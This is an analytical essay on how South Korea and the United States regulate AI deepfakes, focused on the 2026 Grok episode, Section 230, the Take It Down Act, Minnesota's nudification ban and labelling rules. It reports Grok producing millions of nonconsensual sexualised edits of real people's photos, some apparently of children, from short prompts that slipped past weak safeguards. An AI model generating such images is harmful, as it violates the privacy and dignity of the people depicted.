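Only AI businesses have these duties, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. These businesses include companies that build a service on somebody else's model, but not people who only use one. A YouTuber who generates a fake interview is a user, and so is a student who crops the label off a picture before posting it. Companies can label material more flexibly inside their own service than when users take it elsewhere, which is sensible because a picture is more likely to mislead people after it leaves the app.

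The fines are small. Cooley (2026), a law firm, lists fines of up to 30 million won, about $21,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required Korean representative, or disobeying a corrective order. An individual can be fined more than that for making one sexual deepfake. The list does not include failing to label a deepfake, so the science ministry could apparently fine a company for this only if it refused an order to add labels.

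The ministry will generally postpone even these fines, along with investigations, during a grace period of at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A ministry official told TRT World that watermarks were "the minimum safeguard" against abuses such as deepfakes, but companies can omit them at little risk during the first year.

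The labels are no defence to the sexual offence or the 90-day election ban. Outside those 90 days, a campaign video may need one label from the AI company under the AI Basic Act and another from the person who posts it under the Election Act. The AI Basic Act may still help prosecutors indirectly, because someone who removes a company's label before posting a fake confession will find it hard to claim they didn't know the video was synthetic.

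### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the person in it. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). xAI had owned X since March 2025, so one business was the developer, the app operator and the platform. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026.

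The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudity. A typical prompt was "put her in a bikini", according to Channels TV (2026). A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini does not normally meet the Take It Down Act's definition, but it could meet the broader one in Article 14-2.

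South Korea's media regulator wrote to X on 14 January. It asked for a plan to protect young users, including limits on their access to Grok, according to MLex's *X's Grok faces South Korea youth-protection demands* (2026). AJP's *Korea moves fast on Grok as global deepfake backlash grows* reports that the regulator also asked about Grok's training data, filters and lines of responsibility. It did not order X to switch Grok off. The regulator had some legal basis for its requests, since social networks in South Korea must appoint an official to protect minors and report every year, as The Free Press Journal's *South Korea Asks Social Media Platform X To Safeguard Minors* (2026) notes.

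The Personal Information Protection Commission then began a preliminary review, according to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026). The commission does not appear to have announced a result by early December. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada finished a similar investigation in June and found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. Privacy law may suit this problem better than the AI Basic Act because it concerns what a company does with someone's photograph. A label would have changed nothing in Grok's case, since the pictures came from the chatbot's own account and everyone could see that AI had made them.

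xAI limited the feature on 8 January and announced a broader restriction, covering paying users too, within about a day of the Korean letter. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere were pressing the company at the same time, so South Korea cannot claim much of the credit. Korean users who wrote such prompts may have broken Article 14-2, but there seem to be no reports of any prosecution.

American officials also began with letters. On 16 January, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and territories asked the company how it would make Grok incapable of producing these images, delete existing ones, act against the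 users responsible and let people on X stop Grok from editing their content. Three of these four requests concern the company's own product or service rather than the people who wrote the prompts.

### Section 230 when the company makes the picture

Section 230 does not protect a platform from liability for content that it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The site lost its immunity for requiring people looking for a flatmate to state their sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for a blank box in which users could write what they liked.

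Although a chatbot can look like a blank box for users to fill in, Grok produced the body from a few words the user typed. A ruling on advertisements suggests how courts may treat software that adds content of its own. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), investors had lost money after seeing Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which well-known financial figures appeared to offer stock tips. Scammers had allegedly used Meta's generative AI to produce variations of the advertisements. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, describes how a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement promising 10 percent weekly returns, and the tool added a line about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck".

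The federal court in California held that Section 230 did not protect that degree of participation, and let claims for negligence and aiding fraud proceed. It also held that, because Meta's automated review had passed the advertisements, a jury could find that Meta knew they were fraudulent. Tushnet objects that this penalises a company for having automated review at all. A similar argument might apply to an image filter that approves the request "remove her clothes".

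*Bouck* is only a district court's ruling on whether a case can continue, and Meta may still win. But if other courts agree, Section 230 will protect companies from most civil claims for hosting users' deepfakes, but not for generating deepfakes themselves. That distinction could affect X, which did both in January 2026.

### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act's removal duty began more than four months after the worst of the Grok images. It does not cover email or broadband providers. A platform that receives a valid request must also remove duplicates of the image, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), though the Act requires only reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A user of an image generator can produce a slightly different picture in seconds, and the victim then has to report that one too.

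The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reminded 15 large companies of the rule, including X, Meta and Alphabet. In May, it warned a dozen websites offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to break the law by giving victims no way to request removal (FTC, 2026). These warnings will help if the sites display users' pictures. But the rule requires sites to remove pictures and does not ban digitally undressing people, so a site could comply by adding a request form and responding on time. An app that only returns the picture to the customer may have nothing to remove.

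### Suing over the design

The gaps in federal law explain why so many American cases treat Grok as a defective or falsely advertised product. A *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California on 23 January, calls Grok xAI's "product" and blames the company for what Grok does to women and girls. Four people are suing under pseudonyms in a San José class action. One is a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself clothed on 2 January and found Grok's altered version the next day. Another says that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, and that she learned of it after his arrest on charges involving child abuse material.

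So far, the parties have mostly argued over where these cases should be heard. X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas. xAI asked the judge in the San José case to transfer it there, arguing that three of the plaintiffs had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. It also asked the judge to pause the case while related criminal proceedings continued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests in late September. However, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that another federal judge, in New York, let a similar suit move to Texas. Someone whose photograph a stranger altered may therefore have to sue far from home because of terms she accepted to post on X.

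Baltimore sued under its consumer protection ordinance in March, and Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok on 23 November. In *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, Stanciuc (2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. Both states allege that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. Both states also want court orders against further violations, which could matter more than the money if they specify what Grok must refuse.

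X's safety team replied that its rules prohibit such images and that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. In July xAI itself sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The company has a point about users' responsibility, but if a few ordinary words were enough to undress someone in an image, it is hard to say that every user got around the safeguards. The states allege that the safeguards were weak by choice, and Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accused xAI of putting profit ahead of consent (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

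Laws against misleading claims could reward companies for staying silent about safety, though, because a company that promises nothing has made no false claim. Oregon's claim about the product itself avoids this problem, but a court would have to decide, without a statutory standard, how safe an image generator must be.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota has written such a statute. Jessica Guistolise, one of the women who testified for it, said that a friend of more than 20 years had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account to make pornographic images, and had done the same to over 80 other women. CNBC reported in 2025 that he had committed no apparent crime, because the women were adults and he had not distributed the pictures. South Korea would have prosecuted him for making the images, but Minnesota's legislators decided to regulate the tool.

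Minnesota's ban on AI nudify apps applies to altered images that show an identifiable person's intimate part that was not visible in the original, if a reasonable viewer would believe the part belongs to that person. Each violation can cost a company $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Only one legislator voted against the law, which took effect on 1 August.

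xAI sued five days earlier. It objects that the law has no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it covers pictures people make of themselves or agree to, according to Fortune (2026). It also calls the definition of "intimate part" too broad. Minnesota's definition includes the inner thigh and buttocks, which people show on any beach. A consent exception would answer part of this criticism, but an app that accepted a ticked box as proof of consent would protect nobody.

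On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI's delay of almost three months suggested it faced no irreparable harm, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports. xAI is appealing, according to KFIL Radio's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota 'Nudification' Law* (2026).

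Ticong (2026) writes in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the ruling. This is probably the clearest effect of any law on the product so far. If xAI can adjust Grok for a state of fewer than six million people, it could presumably do the same for South Korea.

### Is a model's output speech?

Minnesota argued that xAI has no speech rights at stake because any such rights belong to its users. This argument may not help the state much, because American courts often let a business defend its customers' rights, as when a bookseller challenges a law on behalf of readers.

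The best-known ruling on whether AI output is speech came in a lawsuit over a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the claims proceed, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which is written from Garcia's side. Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

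Pictures have a stronger claim to protection than Conway's ruling might suggest. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court protected computer-generated images without asking whether software had a message to express. Minnesota's law is therefore easier to defend on the ground that a state may protect a real person's sexual privacy than on the ground that AI images fall outside the First Amendment. The privacy defence would not extend to political images. A state that required image generators to refuse to depict any candidate's face would prevent works like the Harris parody from being made, and would face most of the objections that defeated California's AB 2839.

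### Labels and compelled speech

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to South Korea's labelling law. Its start date was delayed to 2 August 2026. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, and carries penalties of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. The companies must embed hidden data in images, video and audio that records who made the system and when it produced the file. They must also offer a free tool for detecting that data. South Korea requires a clear notice on realistic fakes, but California only requires companies to offer users a visible label, which someone who wants to deceive people will decline.

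From January 2027, large platforms in California must also check uploads for such data and show users what they find. Until then, most viewers will not see it. Hidden data may also disappear when someone takes a screenshot, and people who run a downloaded model can remove the code that adds it.

The First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as censorship. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising if the burden is reasonable. The Supreme Court limited this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it blocked the notices California required from centres that discourage abortion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech, because those definitions expressed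 contested opinions.

A hidden record of which program made a file, and when, is about as factual as a disclosure can be, and it doesn't change the picture's message. California also bars the detection tool from revealing users' personal data, which protects anonymous critics. A large visible warning on a satirist's video is much harder to defend, as the ruling on AB 2839 showed. States therefore have a constitutional reason to choose the labels that viewers are least likely to notice. South Korean courts would apply the proportionality test instead, and a modest notice from a company would probably pass it.

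### Washington against the states

States do most of the regulating of developers and apps, so a federal law overriding them would change the American approach more than any single court case. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a national law that would leave state child-safety rules in place.

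An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override by early December 2026. The administration can still support companies that sue. The Justice Department sided with xAI in the Minnesota case, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), which cites Politico. Yet Trump had also signed the Take It Down Act, which his FTC enforces. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to punish people who publish sexual deepfakes and make platforms remove them, while leaving the design of AI tools to their makers.

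A federal law overriding state AI laws would threaten Minnesota's ban and California's transparency rules. The Virginia and Oregon suits would be safer because they rely on consumer laws that apply to every business. Existing federal law has also overridden a state law on AI. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 without intending to settle anything about AI, was enough to defeat AB 2655, California's law on election deepfakes on platforms.

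### How far each approach reaches

South Korea can object to almost any harmful synthetic content without first deciding what kind of speech it is. Its media regulator contacted X within about a week of the worst Grok images, while the first American states did not sue until late November. But a fast response is of limited use if South Korea cannot make foreign companies comply, and many of them ignore its requests for data or removal.

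South Korea can enforce its laws more easily against large companies because they have business in the country that they could lose. In 2022 its privacy regulator fined Google and Meta a combined 100 billion won or so for collecting personal data for advertising without proper consent. Under the AI Basic Act, foreign AI companies must appoint a Korean representative if their total annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won, their revenue from AI services is at least 10 billion won, or they have at least one million daily users in South Korea. TRT World reported that OpenAI and Google qualified. SpaceX's revenue is well above the first threshold, so its merger with xAI may bring Grok's maker under the rule. A representative gives officials someone to contact and fine, but the Act does not require image generators to block requests to undress people.

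South Korea therefore has severe penalties for teenagers who use these tools but weak ones for the companies that supply them. The National Assembly could borrow from Minnesota and require commercial services to block realistic sexual edits of identifiable people. Such a rule would fit the dignity argument behind Article 14-2 and prevent some offences by children too young to punish.

The American approach can change a product for everybody, as the January letters asked and Minnesota's law partly achieved. It also keeps officials away from most political speech, because a state has to identify a harm, a deceptive practice or a defective design. But it is slow and uncertain. Nearly a year after the Grok images appeared, no court has ruled on whether xAI is liable for them, and the company's main changes came from public pressure and one state's penalties.

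Neither approach does much about a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home. The developer cannot withdraw the model, there is no app operator to sue, and no platform sees the picture until the user posts it. Police can enforce South Korea's ban on making such pictures before the user posts one, but only if they find the file.
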